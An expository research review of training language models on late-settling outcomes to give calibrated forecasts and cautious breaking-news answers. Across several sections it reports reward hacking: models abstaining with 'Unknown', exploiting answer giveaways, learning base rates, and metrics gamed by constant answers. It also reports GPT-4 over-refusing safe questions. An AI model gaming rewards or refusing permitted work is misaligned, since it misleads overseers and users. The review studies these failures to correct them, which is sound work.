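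### What the models learned

The comparison of five proper scoring rules gives the most detail about where the gains came from. It trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with each rule, kept everything else the same, and tested the resulting models on 965 questions about news events. The log reward produced the lowest calibration error, and the Brier reward produced the best Brier score, 0.1648 compared with 0.1653 for the next best.

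Each of those figures comes from a single training run. When the researchers ran both rewards three times, the log reward had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), so the original ranking was probably due to chance. The log reward was still better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), although one of its runs was worse calibrated than the best run with the Brier reward. Mantic found the Brier reward more stable in training, perhaps because its penalty has an upper limit, so a developer could reasonably choose either.

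She should probably avoid a rule that concentrates on errors near 50%. The only such rule in the comparison gave the worst results of the five, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095. Probabilities near 0 and 1 also matter more for news, because they determine whether an assistant may report an arrest without hedging or should pass on a warning about an unlikely event.

The researchers also measured how well each model distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. In 72.5% of random pairs containing one of each, the untrained model gave the higher probability to the event that happened. In the three-run repeat, both rewards raised this to only 74.0%, a much smaller improvement than in calibration.

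A statistical breakdown of the improvement gives a similar picture. It estimates how much of the original model's Brier score each kind of change removed:

| Source of the improvement | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|
| Less bias (probabilities too high or too low overall) | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| More information (better separation of events) | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Less noise (random variation in forecasts) | 0.4% | 2.6% |

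With either reward, about 60% of the gain came from correcting bias. Only 27% of the training questions had resolved "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did. So the models may have mainly learned that most of the events people ask about don't happen. Lee and colleagues had warned that forecasting rewards are so simple that a model can earn them without learning to reason properly.

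Better separation accounted for the smaller part of the gain here, which is a problem for anyone hoping to teach provisionality, because provisionality depends on it. But this breakdown comes from one model and one set of questions, and the easy step of learning overall rates may have contributed more in forecasting than it would in news.

### Learning to search and to answer at several dates

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the evidence the model saw. Ye and colleagues instead let their model search a frozen news archive, and rewarded the forecasts it made on several dates before each event resolved. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, and tested it on 230 later events.

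Many of their questions had more than two possible answers. The Brier score they used adds up the squared errors over all the answers and can reach 2, so it isn't comparable with the scores above. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. Training lowered the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of forecasts in which the answer it gave the highest probability was right rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. On another benchmark, FutureX, the model's score fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

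A version trained on the same events with only one date for each reached 0.668, so the extra dates helped even though they added no new outcomes. They helped most with early forecasts, improving the score by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. If the same holds for news, scoring answers about the derailment at 4 p.m., 8 p.m. and the next morning might improve the 4 p.m. answer most, when the least is known. Giving the model a notebook to carry its reasoning from one date to the next did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest this was because their method never rewarded an early note for improving a later forecast.

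Training improved both the model's searching and its judgment, but judgment improved more. When several models made forecasts from the articles that the original and trained versions had found, every model did better with the trained version's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better.

But the trained version was also 0.035 better when neither version had any articles, so more than half of its advantage in judgment didn't depend on the articles. Some of that may be useful knowledge about which kinds of events tend to happen. The remaining 0.025 or so is these experiments' closest measure of whether a model learned to weigh what it reads.

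In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to find its own evidence, using more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Training improved calibration by 30% to 40% and cut search attempts per forecast from 3.8 to 2.25. The trained model outperformed every leading model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost.

The trained model's lead is far too small to matter. It scored 0.254 and Claude scored 0.256 on 265 questions. If the questions were yes-or-no, as most on prediction markets are, answering 50% every time would have beaten both. Fewer searches save money, but in breaking news a skipped search may be the one that would have found the hospital's announcement.

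### How training went wrong

**Extreme probabilities.** In the 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues also trained a model with the standard group-relative update, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. That model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of its extreme forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. For example, when asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, it wrote that the probability was "almost zero" and then answered 0.000.

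Removing the division led to a different failure, in which some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off into fragments. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations, and both problems became less pronounced on the larger training set. Some garbled reasoning is acceptable in a forecaster if the final number is good, but not in an assistant, because people read its text.

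*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that software had written from news articles. The questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gave one short answer to each question and a probability *q* that the answer was right. The reward was an adapted Brier score, 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

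If the model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right and it reports this honestly, its expected reward is

*q*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*².

A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns only 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The model trained on this reward did the latter in about 40% of its answers. Chandak and colleagues fixed the problem by adding one point for every right answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so the best probability to report stays the same. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

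Using this reward for news could do more harm than the problem it is meant to fix. A forecaster does no harm by naming an unlikely prime minister with 10% confidence, but an assistant that names an unlikely bomber could ruin someone's life, even if it is honest about its doubt. A developer who used this reward would have to exclude the claims that the assistant should withhold.

More than 40% of the questions selected by Chandak and colleagues' software contained their own answers. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed through all the filters improved the model more than training on 30,000 with only the giveaways removed.

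Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies the articles. When the model then had to search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, though it improved on FutureX, from 0.612 to 0.583. Ye and colleagues were testing a rival method, so its inventors might have got better results with it. Still, a developer who wants an assistant to search well should probably let it search the frozen archive during training.

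Chandak and colleagues also checked whether their model's probabilities were consistent with each other. After training, they were somewhat more consistent overall, but the probabilities of an event and its opposite became less consistent, by 46% on one measure. An assistant with this fault might give incompatible answers to "Did at least 14 people die?" and "Did fewer than 14 people die?"

### How good AI forecasters are now

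By the end of 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as good as professional ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten Metaculus professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result against superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records.

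This progress is not good evidence for training on outcomes. In March 2026, Thinking Machines reported that the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments combined a general model with software that gathered information. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. Mantic's own system beat most professional forecasters in a fall 2025 tournament without such training.

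Training on outcomes has mainly helped cheaper models catch up with the leading models of their time. After training, GPT-OSS-120B slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro in Mantic's test, and GLM-4.5-Air came within 0.002 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Ye and colleagues' main benchmark. None of the experiments trained one of the strongest models of late 2026. Those models might gain less, since a model that already forecasts well has less bias to correct.

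Given this progress, a current assistant may already have sensible probabilities for news claims such as an early death toll but fail to express them. A developer could ask for these probabilities and score them against settled labels before training anything. If they were good, the project would be easier because she would mainly need to train the assistant's wording.

### Can questions with known answers replace the wait?

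A developer could avoid late labels by training calibration on questions that already have answers, such as trivia or mathematics. Models trained on such questions usually get a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this reward treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. Chandak and colleagues saw this when they rewarded accuracy alone. Their model's adapted Brier score fell below zero, which is worse than it would have scored by never expressing any confidence.

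Mehul Damani and others proposed a remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model gives an answer and a confidence, and training subtracts the Brier score of the confidence from the reward for being right. Chandak and colleagues adopted the same formula for forecasting. A later method, DCPO, tries to address a conflict between the updates that improve accuracy and the updates that improve calibration.

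Some calibration does carry over between subjects. After training only on forecasts, Chandak and colleagues' model was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on two sets of exam questions. This is encouraging, but a news developer who wants to avoid waiting for outcomes needs calibration to carry over in the opposite direction, from known answers to unsettled ones.

Calibration learned on trivia questions would probably carry over to breaking news only in part, because the errors have different causes. When a model gets a trivia question wrong, the fault is usually in its own memory or reasoning, and calibration training teaches it to recognize when those are unreliable. Two hours after a train derailment, an assistant may read the reports correctly and still be wrong because a rescuer miscounted.

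Letting the model read articles during training doesn't solve this problem if the answer key comes from the same articles, because the key is then as limited as a grade given the same day. Some correct answers contradict the articles, and only later evidence can supply them.

Replay training avoids the wait by using past claims that have already been settled. Questions with known answers are plentiful, so a developer might use them first to teach the model to report honest probabilities, then use the scarcer settled claims to teach it which reports to doubt. None of the experiments described here used that order.

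### From forecasts to news answers

A forecast and a provisional news answer both depend on how likely later evidence is to confirm a claim. A scoring rule works the same way for both, since it uses only a probability and a label. The forecasting results could support two conclusions, but the evidence for them is not equally strong. One is that a model trained on forecasts will also handle breaking news well. The other is that the same training method would work on news claims.

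The case for reusing a forecasting model is weak. Whether 14 people died is already a fact at 4 p.m., and the uncertainty is whether the rescuer counted correctly. A forecaster judges what will happen next and can usually take the reported facts for granted. In the comparison of scoring rules, the model was instructed to "treat established facts in the context as true" and to weigh predictions and expert opinions as evidence. But a news assistant has to decide which reported facts are established, and these models got little practice at that.

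Reporters also choose their claims differently from people who write forecasting questions. Only 27% of the training questions in that comparison resolved "yes", whereas 96.5% of the early news claims in the invented sample used earlier were true. Starting from those rates, evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should raise the probability to 79% for the forecast and 99.6% for the news claim, by Bayes' rule. A model that treated news claims like forecasting questions would hedge on claims it should state flatly. It might even repeat ChatGPT's mistake about the Maduro raid, since a good forecaster learns to consider a dramatic event on a given day unlikely.

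Some news claims are planted, which makes the opposite error possible. None of these experiments rewarded a model specifically for spotting a forgery, so training on news would have to include planted stories.

The case for applying the method to news claims is stronger. The method has improved models from several families, and Ye and colleagues needed only 1,028 events. The model could learn all of these differences between forecasts and news from the training data. For example, it could learn the right overall rates for news instead of using Polymarket's. If arrest reports really hold up 95% of the time and early tolls 60%, even a crude sense of which kinds of claims hold up would separate them. However, apart from the eight days of live training by Han and colleagues, these experiments replayed questions that had already resolved.

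The least certain step is the transfer of skill from giving probabilities to writing prose. Chandak and colleagues compared training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions with training on 20,000 questions that required a short answer. On a short-answer test, where higher scores are better, the yes-or-no questions raised the model's score only from −0.009 to 0.004, while the short-answer questions raised it to 0.086. Training on short answers alone did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Skill hardly carried over between the two formats, even though both kinds of question concerned future events.

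A paragraph about a derailment differs from a probability much more than those two formats differ from each other. It also contains numbers such as death tolls, and Chandak and colleagues removed every question with a numerical answer. They also left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Band and colleagues did train a model to express confidence in whole paragraphs, but on trivia and science questions with known answers. Researchers have tested late outcomes with bare probabilities but not yet with prose, which is what an assistant for breaking news needs. Until somebody tries that, the hidden probability proposed earlier is the safer part to train, because it is close to what the late-outcome experiments used.

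## Testing whether the model doubts the right claims

After training, an assistant may write more cautiously because it has learned which early reports tend to be wrong, or only because it has learned that caution earns reward. A useful test scores these two cases differently. It also needs an answer key based on later evidence, unlike the Stanford-led audit, which took its key from the same day's BBC article.

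### When hedging everything scores well

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test, *LiveFact*. They collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them, roughly a third each true, false and ambiguous. Each model then judged every claim "real", "fake" or "ambiguous" three times, using evidence from up to three days before the headline date, up to that date, and up to three days after it.

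The researchers scored the answers against two keys. One held the final verdict on each claim and never changed. The other depended on whether a person could reach a verdict from the evidence. Under this second key, "ambiguous" was correct for 3,698 claims with the earliest evidence, 1,598 on the headline date and 1,489 three days later.

Using the earliest evidence, Xu and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy under the fixed key from its accuracy under the changing key. They call the difference the "reasoning gap" and treat a large one as a sign that the model recognizes missing evidence. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, at 38 points.

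But a program that answered "ambiguous" every time would score 84% under the changing key, above every model tested, and 34% under the fixed one, a gap of about 51 points. Xu and colleagues warn that such a program would look accurate, so they also report macro-F1, which gives the rare verdicts as much weight as the common one. The program would score only about 30 out of 100 on that measure, but they calculate the gap from accuracy.

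The table uses the changing key. The first row is calculated from the label counts.

| Model | Accuracy, 3 days before | Accuracy, headline date | Accuracy, 3 days after | Macro-F1, 3 days before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84% | 36% | 34% | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 71% | 72% | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 76% | 77% | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 50% | 50% | 60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 80% | 82% | 54 |
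| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 67% | 69% | 34 |

Llama-3.1-8B's early macro-F1 of 60 means that it recognized many of the 694 claims that the early evidence could settle, so it did not simply hedge on everything. But its accuracy fell to 50% when better evidence arrived, so its early score is weak evidence of good judgment. GPT-5.2 came closer to what news requires, because it was cautious early and still mostly right later. Qwen3-235B had the best average over all the tests but was too quick to give verdicts at the start. Developers therefore have to compare early and later scores, since the early score alone can't show whether a model doubts a claim because the evidence is weak or because it tends to doubt claims in general.

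Most of GPT-5.2's mistakes were cautious. On the headline date, it called 83.2% of the 1,390 false claims fake, 10.6% ambiguous and only 0.2% real, and it returned nothing for the other 6%. Xu and colleagues describe this as excessive caution, but one of their examples is debatable. A claim stated that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered that the coverage did not clearly support this, while the answer key's label was fake. The evidence in *LiveFact* consists of page titles, source names and publication times, which can hardly show what a diplomat did not say in private. The claim was unsupported, which is different from false, so GPT-5.2's answer seems at least as good as the key's.

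The bigger problem for breaking news is that the set has no claims like a death toll of 14 that reputable sites printed and a coroner later reduced to 9. The false claims are inventions that no outlet reported in good faith. Many of the ambiguous ones attribute a private motive to a politician or add a detail nobody recorded, so they will probably stay unverifiable. On the earliest evidence, most of the uncertainty exists because the event hasn't happened yet.

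The three-day window is also too short. Xu and colleagues chose it because coverage peaks within 48 to 72 hours and longer windows added little, but corrections can arrive long after coverage dies down. In the derailment example, the coroner published the count on day 23, so on day three the key would probably still have marked the toll of 14 as real. A repeat with 4,222 new claims from December 2025 gave much the same results and had the same limits.

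A developer could keep the three sets of evidence and replace the key with settled labels. If a model grades the answers, she should also check that it accounts for the cutoff time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested automated fact-checkers on 1,913 Japanese claims and found that only some of the fact-checkers respond to a stated reference time. A grader that ignores the cutoff might mark a 4 p.m. answer wrong because of something that happened at 8 p.m.

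### How far models move when news arrives

Models give verdicts in *LiveFact*, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured changes in confidence. Their test, *EvolveCast*, compares a model with the crowd of forecasters on Metaculus. When a forecaster commented on a question, the researchers searched for news from the preceding week and kept the article most similar to the comment. This gave them 1,613 pairs of questions and articles. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, first without the news and then with it.

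The abstract reports that models often moved in the correct direction but too little, which somewhat overstates how often they got the direction right. The models matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in 22% to 35% of pairs, and random guessing among the three options would match it in 33%. The scale may explain some of the mismatch, since a model that stayed at 6 while the crowd moved from 60% to 61% counted as wrong. But agreement was no better on a second measure that ignored small changes. When the researchers asked only for the direction, the best model reached 49%.

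The second half is hard to verify. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) points out that the main text does not directly compare how far the models and the crowd moved. It reports the squared difference between their changes, which is also large when a model overreacts or moves the wrong way. Reading the news did leave every model further from the crowd, by 0.021 to 0.024 in squared error. The two larger reasoning models also agreed with the crowd less often when they received every update instead of just the latest.

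These models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Jhang tested 15 set-ups, including much newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on inferences about everyday scenes. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water festival nearby. Adding one new sentence moved every set-up's estimates in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points.

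Jhang also tried opening the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". The models then moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the 15 set-ups. An assistant should discount hearsay in this way, but in some set-ups the wording also produced more moves in the wrong direction. The dataset records only which way a reader should move, so it can't be used to judge whether the discount was large enough.

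Current models can also do the arithmetic. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models identify fictional proteins from a series of measurements and compared their probabilities with the exact ones from Bayes' rule. Models that answered without reasoning broke the rule. When they could reason and run code, they came close to the exact answers over ten or more measurements. But the researchers had fixed the probabilities in each fictional world. In news, nobody tells the assistant how often a rescuer's first count is wrong, so training on settled claims would have to teach it that.

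A model may become more confident as it reads more without its judgment improving. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked two forecasting models, trained by reinforcement learning, as they researched questions. One improved its Brier score from 0.200 to 0.160 on 229 ForecastBench questions and also improved on two other sets. The other became more confident on all three sets, but the paper reports improvement on only two.

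### A check that needs no labels

A developer can find some errors before any claim settles. Suppose an assistant gives each of 100 early tolls a 60% chance at 4 p.m., and by the next morning the average has fallen to 45%. Individual estimates should rise and fall as evidence arrives. But if the average falls every time, the assistant could have predicted the fall, and it should have answered 45% at 4 p.m. For a rational forecaster with probability *p*₀ now and *p*₁ later, the expected later probability is the present one:

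E[*p*₁ | *p*₀] = *p*₀.

Mathematicians call this the martingale property. It says nothing about any single claim, so the check needs many of them.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turned it into a measure in *Martingale Score* by fitting a straight line that predicts the change, *p*₁ − *p*₀, from *p*₀. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model is becoming more confident in its initial answer.

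He and colleagues applied the measure to models' own reasoning, with GPT-4o rating how confident the text sounded at each step. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups that used step-by-step reasoning, with models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 to 0.072. They did not test how models respond to new outside evidence, which is what matters for news.

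The slope also misses the simplest kind of drift. If every toll estimate falls by 15 points overnight, the slope is zero, so a developer must check the average change too. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) report that a 7-billion-parameter model forecasting 500 events gave an average probability of 33% without news and 49% after reading articles about each question. Reading about events can't make them more likely on average, and only 15% of these 500 happened. The model's Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250.

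A related check compares how much a forecaster moves with how much uncertainty it removes. If the martingale property holds, then on average

E[(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²] = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − E[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)].

For example, suppose an assistant gives a claim about a toll a 60% probability, which is equally likely to become 90% or 30% by morning. The squared movement is 0.09 either way. Uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.15, also a change of 0.09. If an assistant swings with each headline, its total squared movement will exceed the fall in uncertainty, because much of that movement removes no uncertainty.

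*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both checks to AI agents and warns that noise distorts them. If a model's first answer happens to be too high, its next one will probably be lower, which looks like drift. If the model's underlying probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points across claims, and each answer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, even an otherwise perfect forecaster would have a slope of −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01), or −0.2. Such noise is common. When Lu and Zhang ran the same forecaster twice, its answers differed by an average of six points. A simple remedy is to ask twice at 4 p.m., then use one answer as *p*₀ on the horizontal axis and the other to calculate the change.

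The developer must also choose the follow-up time beforehand. If she asks again only about the tolls that somebody corrected, the average will fall even for a perfect assistant.

A model can pass both checks perfectly by giving every claim 77.5%, whatever it reads, so passing them doesn't show that a model is good. He et al. suggest using their score as a training objective, but on its own it would reward a model for never changing its estimates.

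### Taking back a false statement

An assistant that revises its probability may still fail to tell the user that its earlier answer was wrong. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested whether models withdraw their own errors unprompted. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", followed each with a wrong answer the model had given, such as Hillary Clinton, and let the model continue. They kept only errors that the model could recognize when asked separately, for instance about where Clinton was born.

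Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters withdrew between 11% and 26% of these wrong answers. They withdrew even fewer on a second set of questions, which named a celebrity's lesser-known parent and asked for the celebrity. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was low partly because it often stopped writing straight after the answer. When the researchers added the word "is" to make it continue, it withdrew 57% of its wrong answers on the first set instead of 26%.

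Training on examples of right and wrong answers raised that model's rate to 85%. But 22% of the answers it withdrew were correct, up from 10% before the training. An assistant trained this way on news might withdraw its claim about the arrest along with the one about the toll. Yang and Jia also left out reasoning models, which often retract answers, so the low rates they found probably don't describe current assistants.

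Models with newer information can still give old answers. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes an earlier test, evolveQA, in which accuracy fell by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed. The models often gave the outdated answer when writing freely, even though they chose the current one from a list. A multiple-choice test could miss this fault, so developers should score an assistant's freely written answers.

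For news, she could show the assistant its 4 p.m. answer and the coroner's report, then ask what happened. The assistant should give the new toll and mention that the earlier figure was wrong. Full Fact's questions before and after each fact check are the closest existing test, but they mostly concerned fakes.

### How each failure shows in the data

A single average can hide several faults, some of which cancel out. Five are worth measuring separately:

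| Failure | What to compare | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform hedging | Confidence in arrests and in early tolls | Both fall together, and resolution stays near zero |
| Denial of surprising true events | Probabilities for improbable but well-reported claims, and how many prove true | Far more prove true than the model expected |
| Copying a source's tone | Two versions of an article with the same facts, one written more confidently | The confident version gets a higher probability |
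| Sticking to a withdrawn report | Confidence before and after the retraction joins the evidence | Confidence barely falls |
| Omission | Doubtful and solid claims that matter equally to the user | The doubtful ones are missing far more often |

Testing for denial requires claims that sound unlikely, like the Maduro raid, and these are rare in a random sample. The developer could ask the model how likely each of many reported events was, without showing it any evidence, and keep those it puts below 5%. The list must include hoaxes as well as true reports, or a model could pass by believing everything. If 80 of 100 such claims prove true, but the model gives the 100 claims an average probability of 30% after reading the reports, it is dismissing real events because they sound unlikely.

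Copying is harder to isolate because an article's wording can be evidence. For example, "police confirmed" should raise the probability of a claim more than "a neighbor heard". The rewritten article should therefore keep every attribution and change only the tone, such as by replacing "at least 14 people died" with "it is now clear that at least 14 people died".

A second version of the test would add four more articles quoting the same rescuer, which should hardly change the model's probability. According to Jhang's summary of other work, models give more weight to claims from institutions than to claims from individuals or social media, but this reverses when a less credible source's claim appears several times. Outcome training alone may not remove this effect of repetition. The models in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, which were trained on market prices, still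 relied on false summaries at the end of training.

The developer should exclude claims that the assistant ought to withhold, such as a suspect's name, before counting omissions. If the assistant makes fewer errors but leaves out more death tolls, it has learned to avoid the subject.

### An experiment to settle the question

None of these tests shows whether late labels are worth the wait. A developer could find out by starting from one model and comparing three versions of it:

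1. **Same-day labels.** The model trains on verdicts from a resolver who sees only what was available on the day of the event. The toll of 14 counts as true.
2. **Settled labels.** The model trains on the same claims and evidence, with the same reward and number of updates, but the verdicts come from later evidence. The toll of 14 counts as false.
3. **A prompt only.** The model gets no extra training, just an instruction to be careful.

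The third version is a serious competitor because it needs almost no resources. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* has a suitable instruction, which tells a model to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging this answer". When Lu and Zhang told their model to consider how often such events happen and to discount speculative coverage, and gave it fewer, more relevant articles, its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184. Answering 15% every time would still have scored better, at 0.127. A general warning can also do harm. In the *NewsEdits 2.0* experiment, one made GPT-4 refuse nearly a third of the questions it could safely have answered.

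A stronger prompt would include the rates themselves, for example, that 95% of arrest reports and 60% of early tolls prove correct. The developer can calculate these rates from the training labels. If training on settled labels doesn't outperform that prompt, the model has learned little more than a short table of rates, which the developer could put in the prompt instead.

The developer must test all three versions on events that neither trained model has seen. This means holding out whole events, preferably ones that begin after the last training event has settled. If the developer split the data by claim instead, a model could be trained on the hospital's statement about the derailment and then tested on the toll.

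The versions should answer the same claims so that she can compare their answers claim by claim. Li, Li and Cong (2026) did this with 3,000 settled market questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* and found that a model's scores varied more between subjects than between versions of Claude. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on questions from after their training cutoffs, and upgrades brought no significant improvement, so 0.01 is a reasonable smallest difference to look for.

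Suppose the paired differences in Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.15, which a pilot would have to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 at the 5% significance level, the developer needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15/0.01)² = 1,764

independent claims. With five claims per event and a correlation of 0.4 between their differences, she must multiply by 1 + 4 × 0.4, or 2.6. That gives about 4,590 claims from some 920 events. If she tests settled labels against both alternatives and halves the significance level for each to allow for this, she needs about 1,110 events. At the 50 events a day assumed earlier, collecting them would take a little over three weeks, followed by the wait for them to settle.

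This calculation accounts for chance in the choice of claims, but not for chance differences between training runs. The forecasting experiments showed that two runs with the same reward can differ enough to change a ranking, so she should train each version at least three times.

A random sample of claims would be a poor test. If 96.5% of early claims are true, a model that gives every claim that probability already has a Brier score of 0.034, which leaves little room to improve by 0.01. The test should include extra claims of the kinds that are often wrong, such as casualty counts and suspected causes. These claims must be chosen by kind, using only what was known at the cutoff time. Choosing them because they later proved false would make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

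She should also report tolls separately, because the effect may be much larger there. If the model trained on same-day labels gives early tolls a 95% probability and the one trained on settled labels gives them the correct 60%, the expected difference is 0.1225, with a standard deviation of about 0.34. By the same formula, 62 independent tolls would be enough to detect it, which would take about two months to collect at one toll a day.

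For tolls, the comparison with the stronger prompt matters most. The table of rates gives every early toll a probability of 60%. A model that has learned to weigh evidence would give a higher probability to a hospital's count and a lower one to a count that five sites took from a single rescuer. If the model's probabilities separate true tolls from false ones no better than the table's do, training hasn't taught it which tolls to doubt.

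The developer should first score the hidden probabilities against the settled labels. Then people who don't know the outcomes should read a sample of the answers and estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The developer can score their estimates against the same labels. If the version trained on settled labels has the most accurate hidden probabilities, but its readers' estimates are no better than those of readers of the other versions, the model has learned which claims to doubt but its answers don't convey that doubt. The developer should then train its wording.
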